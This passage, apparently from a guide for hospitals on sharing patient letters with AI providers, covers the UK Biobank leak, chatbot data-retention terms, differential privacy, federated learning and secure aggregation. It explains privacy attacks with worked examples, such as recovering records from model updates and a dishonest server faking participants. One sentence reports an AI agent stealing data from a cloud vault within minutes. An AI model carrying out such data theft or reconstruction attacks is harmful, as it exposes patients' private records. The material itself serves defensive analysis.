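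The minister also said that three Chinese research institutions had downloaded the data legitimately, as AFP's *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China* (2026) reported. However, the oversight committee's report, which UK Biobank (2026) published in June, says that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login, and that a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. These details come from the researchers in charge at the two hospitals, and the committee acknowledges that it had little opportunity to verify them independently.

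UK Biobank had several of the recommended protections. It had approved the projects, removed names and addresses, and signed an agreement with each institution. Since mid-2024 it had required nearly all researchers to work on its cloud platform. But researchers could download their results, and nobody checked whether they contained volunteers' records. UK Biobank knew about this gap, and in 2025 it had agreed with the government and the health service to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it had such a check.

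Vetting alone could not have closed this gap. If 1,000 teams have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of including someone who misuses the data, the chance of at least one case of misuse in a year is 63%.

UK Biobank suspended the institutions and closed the platform. In *A message to our participants*, Collins, its chief executive, promised daily monitoring and a strict limit on the size of exported files. A size limit helps prevent the theft of whole genomes, but a table of 20 one-byte answers for each of the 500,000 volunteers takes up only 10 megabytes. The committee went further and decided that the platform should stay shut until outputs could be checked, at first by hand. It expected an automated system in early 2027.

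None of this recovers older copies. From 2012, researchers could download data to their own computers on condition that they deleted it when their project ended. The committee now wants UK Biobank to get confirmation of those deletions and audit some of them, which the agreements had always allowed. It also wants outside research on re-identification, because it found a lack of "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" on the subject.

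### The model developer as a recipient

Anyone who types into a chatbot may be giving a company data to use for its own purposes. Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026). Business customers usually get better terms. The table shows OpenAI's terms, taken from its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The retention period for consumer chats comes from a third-party summary, BAA Atlas' *Does ChatGPT train on your data*.

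| | Personal ChatGPT account | Business products and API |
|---|---|---|
| Training by default | Yes | No |
| How to change this | Opt out, for new conversations only | The organisation can opt in |
| Usual retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | For the API, up to 30 days in abuse logs, or none with ZDR |

A doctor who pastes a discharge letter into a personal ChatGPT account may therefore be contributing it to training, even if the hospital has an excellent contract with OpenAI. Even after opting out, if the doctor clicks the thumbs-up button under a summary, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has a separate setting for training on the user's full working environment, and the ChatGPT settings don't affect it.

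Developers may also share conversations with other companies. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action in which two users allege that outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent. The allegation is unproven, but a hospital can ask any developer whether contractors read the hospital's data.

### Unpublished mathematics in a coding tool

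In September 2026 a dispute arose over whether a developer had benefited from a customer's ideas. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating privately, had spent most of a year working on equations that describe fluids. They used several AI models and put all their drafts into Codex. On 15 August they had a breakthrough on the Euler equations, which apply to fluids without viscosity.

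On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each. It set thousands of agents to work on the problems, and within days they solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on his Codex sessions or could access them. OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data, but he says it didn't answer the question about training. He also says that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and that he isn't accusing anyone.

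OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It adds that OpenAI "cannot rule out that de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. A day later the company went further, saying in a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

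That period includes the August breakthrough but not the earlier months of drafts. If the statement is true, OpenAI's model could not have learned the pair's most valuable result from those prompts. Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI had solved a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, and he thought almost nobody else was pursuing that route. In response, OpenAI says it gave every official version of the problem to separate groups of agents. It also points out that its agents solved the Euler problem without an outside force, while the pair had solved it with one. The public evidence doesn't show that OpenAI used Buckmaster's work, but outsiders can't check the denial because they can't see what went into the model.

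De-identification would have done little to protect Buckmaster, because it is meant to hide who wrote something, and a proof is just as useful to a competitor without its author's name. The same is true of a company's source code or business plans. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, complains that AI companies don't explain what using data "to improve model performance" means in practice. He also suggests that a rumour that a problem has been solved may now be enough for someone with a large computing budget to solve it first. No data agreement with a provider would prevent that. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) presents the affair as a test of whether scientists can safely use these tools for unpublished work.

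### Companies that sort their data first

Some large companies had already begun to limit what they share. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported in September that firms were demanding new guarantees or using Anthropic's models less. The main cause was the 30-day retention rule Anthropic introduced in June for its most capable models, including Fable. Its standard business terms do rule out training on customers' data, though.

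In *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用*, 李 summarizes how three companies restricted the use of Anthropic's model Fable. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, stopped offering Fable to its customers and asked Anthropic for an irrevocable promise of zero data retention. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, barred staff from using the model on its proprietary security software. NVIDIA limited Fable to less sensitive work, such as open-source software, and used its own models to monitor its supply chain. Palantir and NVIDIA sell their own AI products, so their caution may be partly commercial.

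Eligible customers can now apply to store the retained prompts and outputs themselves, but Anthropic can withdraw the option. A large US electricity company wanted a permanent guarantee and gave up testing Fable on its core power systems when Anthropic refused. The company still uses Anthropic's products in finance and human resources. The drug maker Novo Nordisk lets staff give Claude public and generic material but no proprietary data.

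A hospital can sort its work the same way. Staff could use an outside model to draft a leaflet on hip replacements, which contains no patient information, but send discharge letters only to a service that has passed the hospital's checks. The rule has to be simple enough for a tired doctor to follow, and the approved tool has to be at least as convenient as the personal AI account on the doctor's phone.

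## Sharing statistics or model updates instead of raw data

People who ask a hospital for records often need much less. A health authority planning clinics may only want to know how many patients have diabetes, and a firm training a model may only need the changes to its weights that come from training on the records. The hospital can send those results without sharing the records themselves.

Statistics and model updates can also expose individuals. In the earlier example of two HIV tables, a single subtraction revealed a patient's diagnosis, and a model update can be used to reconstruct the text used to compute it. Differential privacy reduces both risks by adding noise, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. Secure aggregation protects model updates by showing the coordinator only their sum.

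### How much one person can change

Suppose two datasets, D and D′, are identical except for one person's data. A program M that uses some randomness satisfies differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and at ε = 0 the output can't depend on anyone's data.

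Many systems use a looser version, set out in *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026), which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side to allow for rare cases in which the limit fails. This number has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people. With 10,000 patients and δ = 1/10,000, a program could publish each patient's full record with probability δ, exposing one patient on average, and still meet the definition.

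Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, shows how noise protects people. Suppose a hospital asks 10,000 patients whether they have ever used illegal drugs. Each patient secretly tosses two coins, lies if both land heads, and otherwise tells the truth. A patient who has used them says yes with probability 3/4, and anyone else with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

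If someone was already 10% confident that a certain patient used drugs, the odds were 1 to 9. A yes from that patient raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%, and the patient can still say the answer came from the coin flips.

The hospital can still estimate the total. If 2,000 of the patients have used drugs, it should expect 1,500 yes answers from them and 2,000 from the other 8,000. It doubles the 3,500 and subtracts 5,000 to get 2,000. RAPPOR, a Google system from 2014 that uses randomised response, was one of the first production uses of differential privacy, according to Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022).

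### Who adds the noise

The coin flips make the estimate less accurate. Each answer has a variance of 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, so the number of yes answers has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 3/16), or about 43. Calculating the estimate involves doubling that number, which doubles the standard deviation to about 87.

If the patients trust the hospital, they can all answer truthfully and let it add noise once, to the total. One patient can change the total by at most 1, so the hospital uses noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.3 at the same ε of 1.1. The error is 67 times smaller, but the hospital now holds 10,000 true answers that someone could steal.

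A shuffler is an intermediary that collects the patients' randomised answers, removes their names and mixes them before passing them on. Since nobody can tell which answer came from whom, each patient can use less noise. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard*, give a formula for n people who each randomise their own answer with parameter ε. After shuffling, the result satisfies differential privacy with a smaller parameter:

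ε′ ≤ ln(1 + (e^ε − 1) × (4√(2 ln(4/δ)) / √((e^ε + 1)n) + 4/n))

With 10,000 patients and δ at one in a million, shuffling answers randomised at ε = 1.1 reduces ε to about 0.2. If ε = 1.1 is private enough for the shuffled result, each patient can randomise at ε = 4.4 instead, which means lying only about 1.2% of the time.

| Who adds the noise | ε of the published count | ε against a recipient who can link answers to names | Typical error in the count |
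|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital, after counting | 1.1 | No limit | 1.3 |
| Each patient, with a shuffler | 1.1 | 4.4 | 11 |
| Each patient, without a shuffler | 1.1 | 1.1 | 87 |

The patients have to trust the shuffler to discard names, network addresses and the order of arrival, and not to collude with the recipient. If it does collude, an answer at ε = 4.4 can raise the recipient's suspicion about a patient from 10% to 90%. The other participants also have to be real, because a recipient that controlled 9,999 of them could subtract their answers and read the remaining one.

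Google used a similar arrangement to find new words for Gboard, its Android keyboard. Phones randomised their contributions at ε = 10, and Sun and colleagues calculated ε = 0.315 for the combined result. The lower figure applies only if Google looks only at the totals. At ε = 10, a single contribution can shift the odds of a correct guess about a user's data by a factor of about 22,000, so users depended almost entirely on Google not looking at individual contributions.

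### Training without moving the data

In federated learning, data holders keep their data and send only model updates to a coordinator. Five hospitals could use this method to train a shared model that summarises letters. In each of many rounds, the coordinator sends the hospitals the current model, each hospital computes an update on its own letters, and the coordinator averages the five updates to improve the model.

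The letters never leave the hospitals, but the updates can reveal them. Suppose a model represents a record as the numbers (3, 1, 4), and only that record activates a certain neuron in the first layer. The neuron has weights and a bias, which is a constant it adds. The gradient for the weights is the record multiplied by some number c, and the gradient for the bias is c. If the coordinator receives (0.6, 0.2, 0.8) for the weights and 0.2 for the bias, it can divide the first by the second to get (3, 1, 4).

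Hospitals usually compute an update from a batch of records, so most neurons' gradients combine several records. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, separate them by recovering one record and subtracting its contribution from every gradient that includes it. Suppose a second neuron responds to the same record and one other, with a weight gradient of (1.8, 0.7, 0.7) and a bias gradient of 0.4. The known record contributes (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and 0.1, which leaves (1.5, 0.6, 0.3) and 0.3. Dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient gives the other record, (5, 2, 1).

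By repeating this, a coordinator that only watched an honestly trained network recovered 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128. The attack also recovered all 64 rows in a batch from a table. It needs updates from a single training step and a first layer in which every input feeds every neuron. Small networks that predict risks from tables of patient data often have such a layer, but most modern image models don't.

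In attacks on other models, the attacker usually starts with random data, computes the update it would produce, and adjusts the data until that update matches the real one. According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025), Zhu and colleagues introduced this method on small, simple networks. Geiping and colleagues later recovered higher-resolution images from larger ones.

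Valadi and colleagues found that such attacks mostly fail on modern image models trained in realistic ways, even when an update comes from a single image, though those earlier results had made federated learning look very leaky. Most of these researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software, but they tried to strengthen the attack before concluding that it failed, which makes the result more convincing. They excluded attackers who have learned beforehand what the images tend to look like, and they leave open whether the finding applies to text or tables.

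Even for images, it isn't settled how much model updates reveal about the training data. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacks vision models that clients fine-tune by training a small set of added weights. For batches of four, its method raised the similarity between reconstructed and original images from 0.13 to 0.63 on a standard measure where 1 is a perfect match. The improvement was smaller for batches of 16 and 32.

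Text is what matters for the letters, and there the attacks do better. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, recovered text from updates to Gemma-3-4B, a four-billion-parameter Google model. The table shows how well the recovered tokens matched the originals, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match regardless of order:

| Texts in the batch | No noise | Noise of 0.0001 | Noise of 0.001 |
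|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 94 | 71 |
| 4 | 99 | 42 | 28 |
| 8 | 92 | 28 | 19 |

These texts were only 16 tokens long, while a discharge letter has several hundred. The extra length may not protect the letter, because *SOMP* (2026) reports that its attack outperforms earlier ones by the most on long texts and larger batches. Sending the combined result of several training steps isn't a safe defence either, because *SPEAR++* (2025), an attack on simpler networks, also works on such updates.

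Adding noise helps more. In a separate test, Kalikman and colleagues found that the model's accuracy hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level at which they tested the attack. A hospital could probably add enough noise to disrupt this attack without losing much accuracy, but the experiment gives no ε, so it doesn't show how much protection would remain against a stronger attack.

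This uncertainty has already affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish data protection regulator concluded that one participant might be able to reconstruct the other's private information from the model weights, and the providers did not extend the project. The regulator's caution was reasonable, because the model used tabular data, which is now among the easier kinds to recover. Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that participants assess the specific risks.

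### Adding up updates nobody can read

The coordinator needs only the sum of the updates. In secure aggregation, each pair of participants agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 8 and 2. A and B share the mask 4, A and C share 7, and B and C share 1.

| | Update | Masks | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|
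| Hospital A | 5 | + 4 + 7 | 16 |
| Hospital B | 8 | − 4 + 1 | 5 |
| Hospital C | 2 | − 7 − 1 | −6 |
| Sum | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Real systems do this for every number in the update and work modulo a large number, so each masked value looks random.

If C loses its connection before sending anything, the server gets 16 + 5 = 21, although the updates of A and B sum to 13. The extra 8 comes from the masks that C would have cancelled. To allow for dropouts, each hospital beforehand uses secret sharing to split the key behind its masks among the others. When C drops out, A and B send their shares of C's key to the server, which works out the two leftover masks, 7 and 1, and subtracts them.

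A dishonest server could abuse this by receiving C's −6 and claiming that C had dropped out. It would then learn the masks and compute −6 + 8 = 2, which is C's update. To prevent this, the protocol Google researchers published in 2017 gives each hospital a second, private mask. If C's private mask is 3, it sends −3 instead of −6. The others will help the server remove either C's private mask or its shared ones, but never both. They also compare lists of who dropped out, so the server can't tell some hospitals that C dropped out and others that it didn't.

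Older protocols required phones to stay online for several rounds of messages, but phones often drop out. In the system Gascón and Raykova (2026) describe in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, each phone sends a single message, and small committees of phones help unlock only the total. Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) note in *WillowFold* that an earlier one-message protocol, Willow, also relies on a committee to check that the server added correctly.

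Masks don't help if the server invents the other participants. If B and C are fake, the server chose their updates, 8 and 2, and can subtract them from the total of 15 to get A's update, even though the protocol worked as designed.

Even an indirect statistic can single someone out this way. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes an attacker who wants to know whether Alice's data fall into category one or category two. The attacker mixes her encrypted data with data from 82 fake people in category one and 17 in category two, then asks for the 83rd percentile. When the server sorts the 100 values, Alice's is the 83rd, so the result is her category.

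Noise protects Alice only if the attacker can't remove it. In distributed differential privacy, each participant adds a small share of the noise. For the total noise from 10,000 people to have a standard deviation of 1.3, each share needs a standard deviation of 1.3/√10,000 = 0.013. If the other 9,999 participants are fake and add nothing, Alice is protected only by her own share. Distributed noise therefore requires many honest participants, while a trusted program that adds all the noise itself protects Alice even if she is the only real participant.

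### From phone updates to protected servers

In 2025 Google moved the noise into such a program when it replaced Gboard's earlier search for new words with one that runs in a TEE. Phones upload encrypted words, and the program counts them, adds noise to the counts and releases only words whose noisy count passes a threshold. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) gives ε = ln 3 per device per week, the same as in the survey example. The old method took weeks and often failed for languages with few users, whereas the new one found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

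*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes how Google now trains Gboard's language models in a similar way. Previously, phones computed the updates, and Google used secure aggregation and noise from the phones to limit what its servers could see. Now each phone encrypts its training data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service in a TEE gives the decryption key only to those programs, which train the model inside TEEs and release it with noise. The list and the code are public, so outsiders can check how the programs add noise.

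This also solves a technical problem. The best private training methods use noise that is correlated across rounds, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains that standard secure aggregation handles such noise badly. Because all the uploads are in one place, the program can also plan when to use each one. Over 5,000 rounds, it used each phone's data at most three times, down from as many as eight, which reduces the noise required.

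Daly and colleagues state the privacy limit on another scale, zero-concentrated differential privacy, as ρ = 0.215 for the new English model and 0.641 for the previous one. A standard formula converts this to the usual parameter:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the new model has an ε of about 4.7 and the old one about 8.3. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed as fast with the new model as with the old one. The new model took three weeks to train instead of two months.

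In exchange, the training data now leave the phone. If a TEE fails, Google could see what people typed, whereas a failure of the old system would have let it see updates. Google also runs the machines, so it has the physical access that the interposer attacks require. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker doesn't collude with Google, and they acknowledge that their related system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels.

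Gascón and Raykova's design is safer in this respect. It runs secure aggregation inside a TEE, so someone who broke the TEE would still find no individual data. Google built it to measure how well Android's safety features work, and so far it can do much less than a system that can train a model. Google has not published an ε for it.

A group of hospitals could use these methods, but not at Google's scale. The English model drew on 11.8 million uploads, 6,500 in each round. The noise was 5.16 times the most that one phone could contribute, but averaged over 6,500 phones it was only 0.0008 times that maximum. With 100 letters per round, the same noise would be 65 times as large in the average. A hospital with 4,442 letters would also have to use each one about 113 times over 5,000 rounds, which would require even more noise.

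### Which values of ε are defensible

The survey calculation gives a rough way to judge ε. Suppose an attacker is 10% sure of something about a patient and knows everyone else's data. The table shows how sure the published result could make the attacker in the worst case, ignoring δ. The figures for Apple and the US census come from *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026), which also describes the heart-risk model.

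| Use | ε | The odds grow by up to | 10% can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of recordings in Google's Recorder app | 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| New words for Gboard, per week | 1.1 | 3 | 25% |
| Gboard's new English model | 4.7 | 110 | 92% |
| Apple's keyboard | 8 | 3,000 | 99.7% |
| A federated model of heart risk | 13.4 | 660,000 | Over 99.99% |
| 2020 US census | 17.1 | 28 million | Over 99.9999% |

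Real attackers usually learn much less than this, because they know less and most outputs are less revealing than the worst case. But a mathematical guarantee is meant to cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, and at 13.4 it rules out almost nothing.

*A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* defends ε values of 10 to 15 for complex health models because its own model did no better than chance with ε below 1. It also argues that the noise only has to stop the server from reconstructing exact inputs. That may be true, but the value of ε doesn't establish that the noise does this, so the evidence would have to come from attacking the model. Other organisations' use of similar values adds little support.

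For simple counts, a hospital has little reason to set ε above 1, since the error at 1 is only about 1.4 patients. Adding this noise to each count would have prevented the leak from the HIV tables, because the difference between the two counts would have had an error of 2, and a difference of one patient would have meant very little. The noise is a bigger problem for small counts, because an error of 1.4 is large in a table of 12.

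For a trained model, a value around 5 is reasonable if there are millions of contributors. Above 10, the hospital should keep the model under the same controls as the letters, even though the noise may stop the attacks known today.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Interpreting an ε requires knowing what it protects. Sun and colleagues' 0.315 covers a single word, and each user could contribute up to 60 words, so the ε for all of a user's words could be as high as 60 × 0.315 = 18.9. Similarly, if a hospital protects each letter at ε = 1, a patient with ten letters has an ε of 10. For the Recorder app, *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes ε = 1 as a limit per user, but Cheu and colleagues wrote in the same month that the system protects each upload separately. These descriptions agree only if each user uploads once.

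Repetition also weakens the protection. If the hospital asked the same patients the drug question 11 times, with fresh coin tosses each time, a patient's most common answer would be right 97% of the time. The values of ε add up, so a weekly limit of 1.1 allows a total of 57 over a year in the worst case. Google's key service stops the same program from analysing an upload repeatedly, but it can't stop people from typing similar things every week.

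Vendors can make differential privacy sound stronger than it is. NIST gives the example of a company promising that its software makes re-identification impossible. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's guidance for judging such claims. According to Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, it covers the unit of privacy, the trust model, security and data collection as well as ε. A hospital should ask a vendor for at least ε, δ, the unit of privacy, the period covered and who sees the data before noise is added.

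Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about groups. If a study finds that a certain job damages the lungs, an insurer can raise the premiums of everyone who does that job, including people who refused to take part. This doesn't violate the guarantee of differential privacy, because their own data made no difference to the result.

Secure aggregation also doesn't make the result correct. One of the five hospitals could send an update of 5,000 instead of 2, by mistake or to sabotage the model, and it would hide which hospital had done so. Participants can attach a zero-knowledge proof that every number in their update lies within an agreed range. This limits the damage, but a hospital that trained on false records would still pass the check.

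## Choosing how much to trust each party

No single measure protects the hospital's letters from everyone, and the hospital can't pay for every measure at once. It has to choose whom to rely on, and for which data. It can do this in seven steps:

1. List the data and every party that can reach them.
2. Write down what the hospital relies on each party for, and on what evidence.
3. Strike out data that the task doesn't need.
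4. Rule out anything the law forbids.
5. Compare the designs that remain.
6. Plan for the failure of each assumption.
7. Decide in advance which events will reopen the decision.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), which a US industry body wrote for health organisations, follows a similar order. An organisation first justifies its use of AI, then evaluates vendors, negotiates a contract and installs the product. Starting with the purpose can save a lot of work. For example, a health authority that wants only a count of patients can get one without an AI provider.

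### Writing the list

According to the Health Sector Coordinating Council, many health organisations struggle at the start because their vendor lists are incomplete or out of date. The hospital should list the letters, the summaries, any copies in logs or a search index, and the passwords the tool uses to open patient records. The parties range from the hospital's own administrators to the chip maker.

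For each party, the hospital can write one sentence stating what it relies on that party to do and another giving its evidence that the party does it. For example, it might write, "We rely on the provider not to store letters. Our evidence is a contract and six months in which none of our planted secrets set off an alarm." If nobody can write the second sentence, the hospital is trusting that party without evidence and should find some or remove the party.

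### Sending less

A summary of a hospital stay doesn't need the patient's name or address. The hospital's software can replace the name with a placeholder such as "Patient A", keep the list of replacements inside the hospital, and put the name back when the summary returns. It can also shift all the dates in a letter by the same number of days, so "three days after surgery" stays correct.

Software misses some names. If it finds 99% of them and each letter contains five, the chance that it misses at least one in a given letter is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. About 2,450 of 50,000 letters would therefore still contain a name.

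Leaving the decision to a small AI model can be worse. *P2Skill* (2026) describes a system in which a local model splits each prompt into sub-tasks and decides which ones a cloud model may see. With Llama 3.2 as the local model, 44% of the sub-tasks from medical and banking prompts went to the cloud unchanged in the first run, and every leaked patient name was in one of these unchanged sub-tasks. A separate program for matching identifiers recognised none of the identifiers in the test prompts. Before relying on such a tool, the hospital should try it on a few hundred of its own letters and count what it misses.

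Passwords are easier to keep out of prompts, because a model never needs one to write a summary. The program around the model can hold the password and fetch the records. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, recommends scanning prompts on the user's own computer and blocking any that contain a key. McDaniel's employer sells a tool for this, but the advice is sound, because changing a leaked password the next morning may be too late. Thieves in the Dragos study tried some keys within hours, and McDaniel cites a case in which an AI agent went from searching public code to stealing data from a Microsoft cloud vault in about five minutes.

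### What the law rules out

The hospital can drop any provider that won't sign a data processing agreement or name its sub-processors, which excludes marketplaces with anonymous sellers. It must also check that it has a legal basis for the project and has told patients enough about it, the point on which the regulator faulted the Royal Free.

Some public bodies face stricter rules. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) gives two examples. In July 2026, Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office told government staff not to enter personal data into external or public AI platforms. Since 2023, Taiwan's Executive Yuan has barred its staff from giving personal information to generative AI, but allows closed models on an agency's own premises once it has confirmed that the environment is secure. A hospital under rules like these could go straight to pricing its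 own hardware.

### Six designs

| Design | What is protected | Who must still be honest | Evidence available | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own hardware | Letters, from every outside company | The hospital's administrators and the chip maker | The hospital's own logs and network records | About $2,000 to $240,000 for graphics processors, plus staff |
| Direct provider with ZDR | Past letters, if the provider really stores nothing | The provider, its staff and its sub-processors | Contract, audit report, planted secrets | A few hundred dollars a year for the hospital's letters |
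| Router | No more than at the provider it picks | The router, every provider it may pick, and any company they forward to | ZDR labels, planted secrets on each route | The provider's price plus any router fee |
| Attested TEE | Letters in use, from remote intruders and most of the provider's staff | The chip maker, whoever controls the building, and whoever wrote the enclosed software | Hardware-signed report, published code | Usually under 10% slower, plus staff time for checks |
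| MPC or FHE | Letters, even from whoever controls the servers | For MPC, enough companies not to collude; for FHE, the server, for correct results only | Mathematical proofs, reviewed code | Thousands of times slower |
| Sharing only statistics | Individual records, up to the limit that ε sets | Whoever adds the noise | The value of ε, published code | Small errors in counts |

The hospital can rule out two rows immediately, because statistics can't summarise a letter, and MPC and FHE are too slow. The router adds another party to trust without adding protection, so it is worth using only if the hospital needs many different models. That leaves the direct provider, the attested service and the hospital's own machine.

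### What a machine of one's own costs

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) gives prices for the graphics processors needed to run nine open models. Models of 24 to 32 billion parameters need one $2,000 card, those of 70 to 120 billion need $15,000 to $30,000 of processors, and those of 235 billion to a trillion need $60,000 to $240,000. It may not be necessary to pay for the largest models, since the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b scored 78.2% on a test of graduate-level science, against 79.0% for a model twice its size.

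Complete machines cost more. The cheapest on Dragos's self-hosting list is NVIDIA's DGX Spark, at $6,950. At the high end, *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts a server with eight NVIDIA B300 processors at $1.013 million over five years, or about $200,000 a year, including power, cooling and maintenance.

Would the hospital save money by avoiding a provider's fees? Assume that it writes 50,000 letters a year, and that each takes 1,000 tokens to send and 300 to summarise. At the 2025 prices for GPT-5 that Pan and colleagues used, $1.25 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received, the yearly bill is

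50 × $1.25 + 15 × $10 = $212.50

A $30,000 machine would take about 140 years to pay for itself, even with free electricity. Sending ten times as much text per letter would raise the bill to only $775.

Published break-even times are much shorter because they assume heavy use. Pan and colleagues calculate that self-hosting gpt-oss-120b breaks even against GPT-5 after 31 months, but at 139 million tokens a month, while the hospital would use 65 million a year. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also finds self-hosting much cheaper per token, but at 30 million tokens a day.

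*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) measured the cost of idle time. At one request per second, self-hosting cost $7.60 to $15.25 per million tokens, which is 17.5 to 36.3 times the cost calculated by assuming full speed. The hospital would send requests far less often, at about one letter every ten minutes.

*From Hype to ROI* (2026) counts renting processors by the hour as self-hosting. Renting avoids the purchase, but the hospital must again trust the cloud company. Software can also add a cloud company to the parties the hospital must trust. Ollama, a free program for running open models on one's own computer, also has a cloud mode, so the hospital should check which mode its staff are using.

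### What protection is worth

Since its own machine won't save money, the hospital has to decide how much it would pay for privacy. Suppose that an exposure of the letters would cost $5 million, and that attested hardware lowers the yearly chance of one from 2% to 0.5%. Both chances and the loss are assumptions. On average, the hospital avoids

(2% − 0.5%) × $5 million = $75,000 a year

So it should pay up to $75,000 a year more for the attested service than for the direct provider.

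The next table adds two assumed prices. The attested service costs $40,000 a year more than the direct provider, mostly for a dedicated machine and staff time. The hospital's own machine costs $120,000 more, of which $10,000 is for hardware and the rest is for staff. Pan and colleagues leave staff out of their costs. The last three columns add the extra cost to the average yearly loss.

| Design | Extra cost per year | Yearly chance of exposure | Total if exposure costs $1 million | If it costs $5 million | If it costs $50 million |
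|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct provider with ZDR | $0 | 2% | $20,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Attested TEE | $40,000 | 0.5% | $45,000 | $65,000 | $290,000 |
| Own hardware | $120,000 | 0.3% | $123,000 | $135,000 | $270,000 |

The direct provider is cheapest if an exposure costs less than about $2.7 million, the attested service is cheapest from there to $40 million, and the hospital's own machine is cheapest above that.

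The chances of exposure matter just as much. If a provider's staff can reach the memory slots, attestation may lower the risk only to 1.5%, so the protection would be worth $25,000 a year, less than it costs. A hospital with weak security might have a 1% chance of exposing letters through its own machine. Using that machine would then be riskier than using the attested service, as well as more expensive.

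If removing names cuts the cost of an exposure from $5 million to $2 million, attested hardware is worth only $30,000 a year, and the direct provider becomes the better buy.

### Losses that happen once

The hospital can't learn these chances from experience. Its chance of seeing no exposure in ten years is 82% if the true chance of one is 2% a year, and 95% if it is 0.5% a year. Ten years without an exposure would therefore hardly help the hospital tell a good provider from one four times as risky. The Dragos study doesn't provide a rate either, because many of its 2,000 routes could lead to the same provider.

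An average loss also differs from the loss in any actual year. A 2% annual chance of losing $5 million averages $100,000 a year, but a hospital facing that risk loses nothing in most years and might have to close a ward in the year of a breach. It may therefore reasonably pay more than $75,000 to avoid that. Insurance can spread the financial loss, but it can't restore patients' privacy once their diagnoses are exposed.

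The $5 million includes only what the hospital would pay. If an employer learns of a patient's psychiatric illness, the patient may lose a career without suing anyone, and the estimate would leave out that harm.

For these reasons, the hospital should set a limit before it looks at averages. For example, it might bar any design with more than a 0.5% yearly chance of exposure from handling psychiatric letters, then choose the cheapest design that qualifies. It should also repeat the calculation with pessimistic figures. If two designs have similar results, the hospital should prefer the one that sends fewer letters, because it can send more later but can't take back those it has sent.

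### Different letters by different routes

The hospital can trust different parties with different prompts. *PRISM* (2025) describes software on the user's device that sorts prompts by sensitivity. Low-risk prompts go to a cloud model, and high-risk ones stay with a small local model. For those in between, the device adds noise to the prompt, the cloud model writes a rough outline, and the local model turns it into an answer. Adding noise to discharge letters would be unwise because it could change a dose, but the hospital can use the other two routes.

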